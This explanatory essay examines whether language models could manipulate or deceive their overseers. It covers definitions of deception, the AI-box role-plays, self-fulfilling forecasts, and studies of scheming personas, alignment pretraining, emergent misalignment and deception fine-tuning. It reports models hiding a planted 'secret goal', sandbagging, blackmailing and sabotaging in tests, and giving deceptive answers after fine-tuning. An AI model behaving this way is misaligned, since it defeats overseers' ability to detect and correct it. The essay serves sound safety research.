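# Could a language model manipulate the people who oversee it, and is deceiving people harder for AI than mathematics?

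## What is being asked, and about what kind of system?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions and write software, and companies increasingly let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers rely on people to rate a model's answers during training, test it for dangerous behaviour before release, and afterwards review records of what it did. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have asked whether a model might mislead or pressure those people into approving work they should reject or continuing to run a system they should stop.

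To manipulate the people who oversee it, a language model would have to produce manipulative text without being asked, and the text would have to work on people who have reason to be suspicious. Either could be true without the other. The debate also compares deception with mathematics. AI systems have become very good at mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. There is no comparable way to check lies, and humans have a long evolutionary history of dealing with liars, so deceiving people may be harder to learn.

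### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and lying

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Showing someone a timetable to get them to take an earlier train is fair persuasion. Some writers use the word only for fair argument. Jones and Bergen (2024) prefer the broad sense in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, because people and models trying to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair methods. There may also be no sharp line between the two. For example, a speaker who mentions only the true facts that support their case is somewhere in between.

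Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around a person's judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He can still make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, nag, sulk, exaggerate, or make her doubt herself until she relies on his advice. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. One influential proposal defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits trickery well but not nagging, since Tonya would almost certainly notice it. This matters for AI oversight because a definition that required concealment would exclude a model that openly pleaded with the person checking its work or wore that person down. The wider definition, getting around a person's judgement, covers deceit, pressure and the exploitation of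 a weakness.

Lying has a more settled definition, though it is still disputed. According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. If Sophie has homework but tells Nicole that she got none today, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied without deceiving Nicole. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade turns out to be there.

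Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a lie. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a true but misleading answer a palter. An overseer who only checked each sentence of a model's report against the facts would not catch it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, forbids outright lies, including white lies, as well as false impressions created through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis.

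These definitions rely on belief and intention, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has either. Jones and Bergen avoid the dispute by looking at behaviour. Models often produce falsehoods that bring no consistent advantage, which researchers call hallucinations. The review calls it strategic deception when a system can give the true answer, and does so when truth is rewarded, but gives a false one when falsehood is rewarded. This gives "on purpose" a meaning that an experimenter can test, by changing the incentive and seeing whether the answer changes.

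### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. The next stage is pretraining. The model is a network of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. A training program gives the network a stretch of existing text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

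Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is the start of a proof or a fraudulent email, the model writes the rest. What it does well depends on its training distribution, meaning the range of texts it learned from and how often each kind occurs. Pretraining does not measure how the model's own words affect a reader.

That changes in the next stage. Developers usually begin by training the base model further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. Then they have the model produce its own answers, ask people which ones they prefer, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback or, more plainly, training on human approval. The reward depends on what a person thought of the answer, which is usually but not always a good guide to whether the answer was right.

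For some tasks, a program can check a model's answers in place of a person. It can compare a sum with the known result, run code against tests, or check a formal proof line by line, and developers can use the result as a checkable reward. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this training, combined with letting models write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Systems that work this way reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and have since gone well beyond competition problems.

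Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store and a computer on which it can run commands. These tools let it work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Developers also train models on agent tasks and reward them for completing those tasks. An agent's overseer often sees only a summary or sample of its work.

Jones and Bergen list three ways a model could come to deceive people. It might imitate deceptive text from pretraining, later training might reward it for text that persuades or misleads, or someone might instruct it to persuade in the conversation itself. In the third case, the person giving the instruction supplies the motive, so a model that starts manipulating people unasked would probably do so through one of the first two.

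### Who the overseers are, and what one can measure

An overseer is anyone who tests, grades, monitors or approves the work of an AI system. Examples include a contractor who compares two answers during training, a researcher who puts a model in a tempting situation to see what it does, and an engineer who reads an agent's changes to a program before accepting them. A user who asks for a recipe oversees very little, but the same user becomes an overseer when asked to approve an agent's proposed purchase.

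In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells Claude to influence those it answers to only by legitimate means. Claude answers to Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. Askell and Carlsmith write there that training is far from perfect, so any given version might have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. A model that manipulated its overseers would prevent them from doing this. The rule describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the document concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

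The question covers both propensity, meaning whether a model would try to manipulate an overseer unasked, and capability, meaning whether it would succeed if someone made it try. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows why neither can be used as a measure of the other. The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model Gemini 3 Pro, then rated the belief again and made choices with real consequences, one of them involving money. A control group instead read information cards, which were also slanted. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative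 tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without naming any tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Frequent manipulation can therefore have little effect, and a model can change minds while rarely using it, especially since a good argument may have persuaded some participants. The experiment is less informative about what a model does on its own, because both conditions gave the model its goal and the milder one also forbade deception. Neither could show whether the model would adopt a hidden goal that nobody had given it.

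Capability and propensity are both harder to measure if the system reacts to the measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of low propensity than it looks. Capability tests can also be distorted by sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a poor answer while implying that it is doing its best. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research group Forethought, places models' current capability somewhere between that of the ordinary person and that of the ordinary professional persuader.

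### Two problems that share a name

"Detecting deception" can mean a person catching a model or a model catching a person. A model trying to deceive its overseer has to overcome the overseer's suspicion. The overseer may ask the same question twice in different words, look at the files, or consult a colleague, and the deceptive text has to remain convincing through all of these checks. To get better at deceiving through training, a model would need some signal of whether its earlier attempts had worked.

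The roles are reversed when an insurer uses a model to find dishonest statements by claimants. The claimant may be lying, and the model has to detect it from the wording or whatever other input it receives. Developers of such a model need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each statement was a lie, and they seldom have it outside the laboratory.

Some of the same knowledge about people may help with both deceiving them and detecting their lies, but a convincing liar can be bad at spotting other liars, and the same could be true of a machine. For example, a model that fails to spot lying claimants might still fool the engineer who reviews its code.

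### The AI-box role-plays

People worried that an AI might manipulate its overseers before today's language models existed. Around the turn of the century, some people who discussed advanced AI online proposed keeping it safe in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they trusted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the programmers were the weak point. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the usual argument between the two sides and reported that he had tested it twice, playing the AI himself.

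In the game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk by private text chat for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, staked $10 against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 against David McFadzean that July, and both let him out. The players in these two games agreed only to secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a protocol and said he had already followed its restrictions on the AI player. Under the protocol, the AI player may not offer bribes or make threats outside the story, and a gatekeeper who types the release phrase by mistake has not lost. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking.

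Yudkowsky played five games, winning the first three and losing the last two. LessWrong's wiki page *AI Boxing* also records 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own opponents, set no time limit, and won many but not all. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later gatekeeper's defeat, so the AI player's success does not depend on one gifted player.

Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. When asked for them in July 2002, he replied that he did not want readers to look them over and decide that they would not have been convinced. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot learn most of what the games might have taught them. Nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to fatigue, or to a wish to help make a point about AI risk, and giving in cost the first two gatekeepers no more than $10 and $20. Yudkowsky himself called the results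 "strictly anecdotal evidence". Most importantly, a human played the AI every time, so the games show very little about machines. They do suggest that firmly resolving in advance to refuse is weaker protection than some people suppose.

The sealed box is much less relevant now that companies give their models web access and let them run code. An overseer today is more likely to face a string of small decisions, such as whether to accept a test result or a change to a program, than one request for freedom. The underlying disagreement remains, and in 2021 Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, took it up again, using mathematics as the point of comparison. One intuition is that a person who has decided to say no can keep saying it, whatever the model writes. The other is that words change people's decisions all the time, and that a mind much better than ours at finding the right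 words would find ones that work.

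## Would a system trained only to predict human text try to manipulate its readers?

During pretraining, nobody reads what a language model writes. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

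Each term contains the probability that the model assigned to the actual token based on the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss at a step is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9 and 0.693 if it was 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

The case that a pure predictor would not try to manipulate anyone starts from this formula. Every x in it is a token that existed before the model made its prediction. Suppose the text is an old forum post in which a customer asks for a refund, and the next word is "please". The model can lower its loss by giving "please" a higher probability, but not by persuading the customer to write something else, because the customer wrote the post years ago. It also can't make later predictions easier by giving a worse prediction now, because the program supplies the real word "please" as context for the next step, whatever the model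 predicted.

There is a more general way to put this. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers used token i a fraction qᵢ of the time, and the model gives that token the probability pᵢ. The model's average loss is then

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and is zero only when they match. Stored text fixes q and therefore H(q), so the model can improve only by making its probabilities more accurate.

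Proving theorems is similar to predicting text, because neither a proof checker's verdict nor the next word of an old forum post depends on persuading anyone. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which represents training schemes as cause-and-effect diagrams, puts theorem proving in the same class as learning from labels that are independent of the system's answers.

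### What prediction training might build

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He thought they might understand the world better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. His example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on a great many memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that much more capable systems would need deeper ways of solving problems.

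Later progress hasn't settled this. Language models have become far more capable, but developers also added reinforcement learning to their training, so today's models are poor evidence of how capable prediction alone would have made them.

Ngo's suggestion also has a weakness. Human text is full of people making plans, and to predict them well, a model needs some way of working out what a planner will do next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of whether predictors can be used safely, concludes that pretrained models will probably have the machinery for long-term planning, even if they use it only to predict planners, and that later training might lead them to use it for other purposes. Part of Ngo's point still holds, because pretraining gives no obvious reason for a model to connect this machinery to goals of its own.

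The loss is also the same for two systems that make the same predictions for different reasons. As the title of the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* suggests, "predictor" describes a task, not the kind of system that performs it. A language model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, or an agent that seeks power and predicts well only to get through training. Such an agent could manipulate people as soon as it had the chance.

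Such an agent would need a goal that reaches beyond its training. It would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training and that training will change it. There is an argument that pretraining is unlikely to produce either. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps that lower the loss on the current batch of text. A slightly longer-term goal doesn't help to predict that batch and may get in the way. It would start to help only if it extended past the rest of pretraining and much of the supervised training afterwards, so a small step in that direction brings no benefit. Neither such a goal nor situational awareness is useful for deceit without the other, so training wouldn't favor developing either one first. Most text on the internet also contains nothing about the situation of the model reading it.

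The part about goals is more convincing than the part about awareness. Knowing how AI systems work helps a model predict machine-learning papers, the behaviour of AI companies and text that other models wrote. Awareness can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to deceit, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts that it eventually will.

According to that analysis, pretraining is still less likely than most other training to produce deceptive agents, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A system that already has a good model of the world needs little more to adopt the goal of predicting the next token. Satisfying human preferences is a much more complicated goal, so training for it might more easily produce a system that has some other, simpler goal and acts as if it had the intended one. This argument is about which of many possible networks training is likely to find, so it is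 a reason for optimism rather than a proof.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. They observe that most of those arguments require some subroutine inside the imitator to go wrong. But manipulating people is much easier than causing extinction. People manipulate each other all the time, so a perfect imitator of people would do it too.

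### Characters who manipulate

If a base model is given the opening of a fraudster's letter to a widow, the best prediction is that the fraud continues. When the real next sentence is a lie, a model that predicted the lie has a lower loss than one that predicted the truth. Training on this loss therefore rewards a model for learning how manipulators write, but not for manipulating its own readers.

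Some researchers describe a pretrained model as a simulator. On this view, the network is something like a general rule for how text continues, and the rule produces characters with their own aims. A fraudster in the text wants a widow's money, but the network would just as readily generate the detective who arrests the fraudster. It might also generate the fraudster's downfall, since many stories about fraud end that way.

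This distinction matters little to a real widow who receives the letter, but it changes what an overseer should expect. A simulated manipulator lasts only as long as the text fits that character, and the next conversation may contain a different one. A system with a lasting goal of its own could return to the same plan in every conversation.

The simulator view also gives a rough idea of how often a pure predictor would manipulate people. Suppose that in some kind of conversation, one human reply in a hundred is manipulative. A perfect predictor gives such replies a total probability of 1%, so picking replies at random according to its probabilities will produce a manipulative one about once in a hundred tries. Over a hundred separate conversations of that kind, the chance of at least one manipulative reply is about 63%. Once a manipulative line appears in a conversation, it becomes part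 of the context and makes further manipulation more likely.

A pure predictor would manipulate people about as often as human writers did in similar contexts. The wording of the prompt can raise or lower that rate, and so can changes to the training text, which researchers have tried. In all of these cases, the model gains nothing if a reader is deceived.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

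A more serious objection concerns predictions about future events. The theory of scoring forecasts usually assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which is often false when people act on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

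Suppose that announcing the probabilities p changes the real probabilities to f(p). The average loss becomes

H(f(p)) + D(f(p)‖p)

The first term is no longer fixed, so a forecaster can lower the loss not only by being accurate but also by making the world easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to take their money out. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

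f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% come exactly true. Here are the average losses for these three and for two forecasts that are slightly off, using the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
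| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.252 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same loss, although the bank usually survives after the first and fails after the second. The forecast of 60% is just as accurate, but its loss is twice as high because the outcome is more uncertain. Announcing about 97% gives the lowest loss, but it exaggerates the danger and makes a run very likely. A forecaster who cared only about minimizing loss would therefore frighten the bank's customers.

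The problem affects more than one scoring formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, when forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the real probability unless the forecast is a certainty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also shows that the usual scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and presents a class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that avoids this problem.

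A forecast can also manipulate the person who relies on it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring forecast for this group is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care. Most of these patients then die, so a forecast as high as 70% looks fairly good in hindsight. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 1.03 for a forecast just above the threshold. If the doctors oversaw the system by checking its forecasts against the deaths, they would favour the forecast that misled them.

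A language model would not learn to do this directly from stored text, because the outcomes are already on record. Gradient descent moves each forecast towards the recorded outcome without testing whether a different forecast would have changed it. Hudson notes that the forecasts would not settle at 70% even if the hospital kept collecting new records and training on them. They would swing back and forth across the threshold. A high forecast brings extra care and fewer deaths, which lowers the next forecast. Patients then lose the extra care, more of them die, and the forecast rises again.

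Retraining can bring back self-fulfilling forecasts in other cases. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts the runs, trains the model to match that count and then repeats the process. A first forecast of 55% gradually falls towards 10%, while one of 65% rises towards 90%, so what happens to the banks depends on the first forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several kinds of repeated training lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling or close to it. But retraining in this example doesn't involve searching for the forecast with the lowest loss, so it doesn't end up at 97%.

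Language models are already part of a looser loop of this kind. People post text by language models online, and developers may collect it to train the next model. If a model often explains a formula in a particular way, that explanation could spread through articles and make the next model more likely to give it too. Such influence could be harmful even without any attempt to influence anyone.

A model would learn to steer events only if some process favoured forecasts because of their effects. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers and markets might keep whichever models had the best record in use. A developer who tests ten forecasters on live events and keeps the most accurate could unknowingly choose one that makes events more predictable.

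The answer also depends on what a model does in situations its training never covered. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training on stored text neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. If someone asks it for a share price a year from now and then trades on the answer, it has to extend what it learned to a new case. The training text includes human forecasters who consider how others will react to their forecasts. A model that reasoned in the same way might look for an answer that would still be right after people had read it, such as a forecast of a market fall that itself causes the fall. Since people tend not to carry out plans that look bad, such a model might also favour futures that merely look good to them.

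Every step in that story is possible, but several are uncertain. The model has to expect people to act on its answer and choose the answer that will be most accurate once they have, even though its training only required it to continue old text. Asking only about the past is a partial safeguard, since a prediction cannot change what has already happened. But this works only if the model has the date right, because a model that mistakenly believes it is living in the period it is predicting could still try to influence events.

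### Skill without a motive

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing could be cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Its author could multiply 89 by 97 and write down 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. With large enough primes this becomes practically impossible, but the training would still reward any progress.

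To predict a particular person's mistakes, a model likewise has to know which mistakes that person makes, but it need not be prone to them itself. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing a character less clever than herself.

Some readers objected to parts of the argument. One pointed out that a real network has a limited size and design, so we can't infer much about what it will achieve from what a perfect predictor would need. Defenders answered that the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. Some of the critics accepted this claim.

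Human text contains both attempts to influence people and their responses. A negotiation includes the offer and the reply, and an account of a fraud may include both the fraudster's messages and what the victim did next. A model that gets better at predicting the responses learns which words work on which people. It might eventually predict this better than any of the writers it learned from could. A model can have this skill without any tendency to manipulate people, just as an actress can play a swindler convincingly without wanting anyone's money. But a user or a later stage of training could supply the motive, and the model would already have the skill.

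In the 2021 exchange, Ngo hoped that a system which only solved intellectual problems would be less dangerous than one that tried to change the world. Yudkowsky replied that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." This is true of any text that someone reads, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system must be harmless because it only writes. It is a weaker answer to the argument from the loss, because nothing in pretraining selects the model's outputs for their effects on people. A weather forecast similarly affects how many people carry umbrellas, but the forecaster doesn't choose it for that purpose.

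People can select text for its effect once the model is in use. For example, a charity might have a base model write fifty appeals, test them on donors and send out the most successful. If that appeal makes donors feel guilty, the charity will have selected manipulative text, whether or not it meant to. This can happen without any change to the model's weights.

### Why today's models are different

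Training a model only to predict stored text doesn't reward it for changing what a reader believes, so a general drive to manipulate people would have to come from somewhere else. The model could still write a manipulative character, and if it were used for live forecasting, it might respond in ways that nobody trained it to.

The models that most people use have had more training than that. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, all the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents that their developers hold close to a purely predictive base model. In the simplest version, training tries to maximise

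average reward − β × D(new model‖base model)

The second term penalizes departures from the base model's probabilities, and β sets the penalty's weight. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The penalty keeps the new model close to human text, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the base model gives a manipulative answer one time in a thousand, all honest answers earn the same reward, and the manipulative answer earns 7β more. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, the new model gives the manipulative answer slightly more than half the time. If the manipulative answer earned less than the honest ones, the same training would make it rarer than in the base model.

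It is still unclear how reinforcement learning changes a model trained to predict text. The model may still be predicting text, but as a particular character, such as a helpful assistant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and considers it plausible but uncertain. If so, developers could concentrate on choosing a trustworthy character. Alternatively, training may repurpose the planning machinery that the model used to predict people, so that the model now uses it to get reward. Choosing a different character would then help much less, because the model would pursue the same objective whichever character it presented.

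When a model is trained with rewards, it produces its own answers, and the rewards those answers receive change its weights. A proof checker gives no extra reward for persuasiveness, but if a person gives the reward, an answer can score well by changing what that person believes, whether or not the belief is true.

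## Which strategies does the training text make likely?

A pure predictor manipulates people about as often as human writers did in similar contexts, so how it treats an overseer depends on which training texts resemble the overseer's question. Suppose an assistant has sent its supervisor a program without testing it, and the supervisor asks, "Did you test this?" The assistant could admit that it didn't, give a true but misleading answer such as "The tests are in the folder", or lie and say yes. A model that predicts the assistant's reply assigns a probability to each strategy.

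Much depends on who seems to be speaking. If several kinds of speaker could be writing the assistant's lines, then

P(strategy | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(strategy | speaker, context)

where the sum runs over the possible speakers. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Speaker | Chance that this is the speaker | Admits it | Misleads with a true answer | Lies |
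|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious colleague | 80% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Employee afraid of losing the job | 18% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Scheming machine from fiction | 2% | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The chance of a lie is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.065, or 6.5%. The chance of an admission is 82.5%. Suppose the conversation began with a notice that the assistant is an AI and that the company will shut it down on Friday. If the notice changes the shares to 50% for the colleague, 20% for the frightened employee and 30% for the scheming machine, the chance of a lie rises to 23.5%. The increase comes entirely from the larger shares of the two speakers who lie more often, since each speaker's own chance of lying is unchanged.

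The context also includes the assistant's earlier replies. If the assistant lies in the original conversation, then by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence) the conscientious colleague's share falls from 80% to 12%, while the frightened employee's rises to 69% and the machine's to 18%. The chance that the assistant lies when next asked the same kind of question is then about 29%.

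A real network stores no such table and has learned from far more than three kinds of writer. But the formula shows why we couldn't predict how a model treats its overseers just by counting the lies in its training text. We would also need to know which writers the model draws on when the speaker is an AI.

### Honest colleagues and scheming machines

Much of the text that language models train on was written to inform, including most manuals, encyclopaedias, laboratory reports and answers on programming forums. Training text also includes sales pages, phishing emails, propaganda, and books of advice on winning people over or handling a difficult boss. Novels describe a deceiver's private reasoning, which real deceivers rarely publish.

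This mixture can be read as reassuring, because most recorded human conduct is cooperative and people usually answer simple questions about their work truthfully. A model that imitates them should usually do the same. The record probably makes people look somewhat more honest than they are, because an undetected lie reads like a true statement, but that alone doesn't make deceit the most likely reply.

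The other reading focuses on the speaker being an AI. Until recently there were few real AI assistants to write about, but novelists and film-makers had been inventing treacherous ones for decades. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, deceives its crew and kills most of them. Safety researchers have added detailed accounts of how an AI might hide its aims from its developers. A model that draws on text about AIs whose makers are about to replace them may therefore have examples of deceit to follow.

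Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of such a script in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep the goal hidden, then gave the user a harmless answer. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so the model probably drew on that writing. Because the researchers told the model it had a secret goal, the example doesn't show how often it would invent one unprompted.

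Both readings can be right, each for different contexts. The practical question is whether the model treats an overseer's request as ordinary work or as the start of a dramatic story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a sign of the second in tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs it had learned in pretraining, especially when the name didn't connect the story to the character Anthropic had trained.

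### Changing what the text says about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such text by pretraining models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text filtered with a list of terms to remove discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. One model's documents described AIs that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that considered misbehaving and decided against it.

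The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be loyal to the assistant's own goals while evaluators believe otherwise. The added documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

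| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the choices. The model that had read little about AI wasn't answering at random, since guessing would give 50%. The good examples also helped in situations their documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook situations, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many bad examples.

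All four models then went through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one first trained on ordinary text. The model first trained on extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to identify and suppress. Deleting every story about a treacherous AI might therefore be the wrong remedy.

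These models were small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from deceiving a real supervisor. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The documents were added during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training in which the model learns from more text. One copy was given 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

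On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three copies still scored in the expected order, though closer together. The difference mostly disappeared in ordinary conversations, including a test for deception based on real ChatGPT traffic. There, the copies trained on either set of documents about AI usually behaved as well as the copy trained on neither, or better. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores were about the same. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the issue of misbehaviour more noticeable to the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

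Kutasov and colleagues had more success training a base model on discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, then on general conversations. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

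The difference from OpenAI's result may come from the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. The documents also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether the later training was responsible. Results on fiction differ too. In Tice and colleagues' study, stories with kindly machines, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The stories that worked at Anthropic explained why a character acted as it did, which may have helped, and a larger model may also learn more from a story.

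Anthropic's result doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is more direct evidence, since its developers removed the suspected cause, but the filter also removed a lot of harmless writing about AI.

### Narrow lessons that spread

Training text about one subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes how the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect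 was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for programming.

In the control groups, secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The educational examples also contained insecure code but gave a different apparent reason for writing it, so insecure code alone can't explain the change.

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, used false answers instead of bad code. They fine-tuned four models on 1,500 questions and answers in five subjects, such as geography and music. All 300 answers in one subject were misleading, and the rest were true. The researchers counted a later answer as deceptive if it was wrong on a question that the original model could answer. GPT-4o gave deceptive answers to 64.72% of test questions in the subject with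 misleading training answers, but only 2.98% in the others. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 91.80% and 4.64%. An overseer who tested such a model on geography could easily miss that it gave deceptive answers about music.

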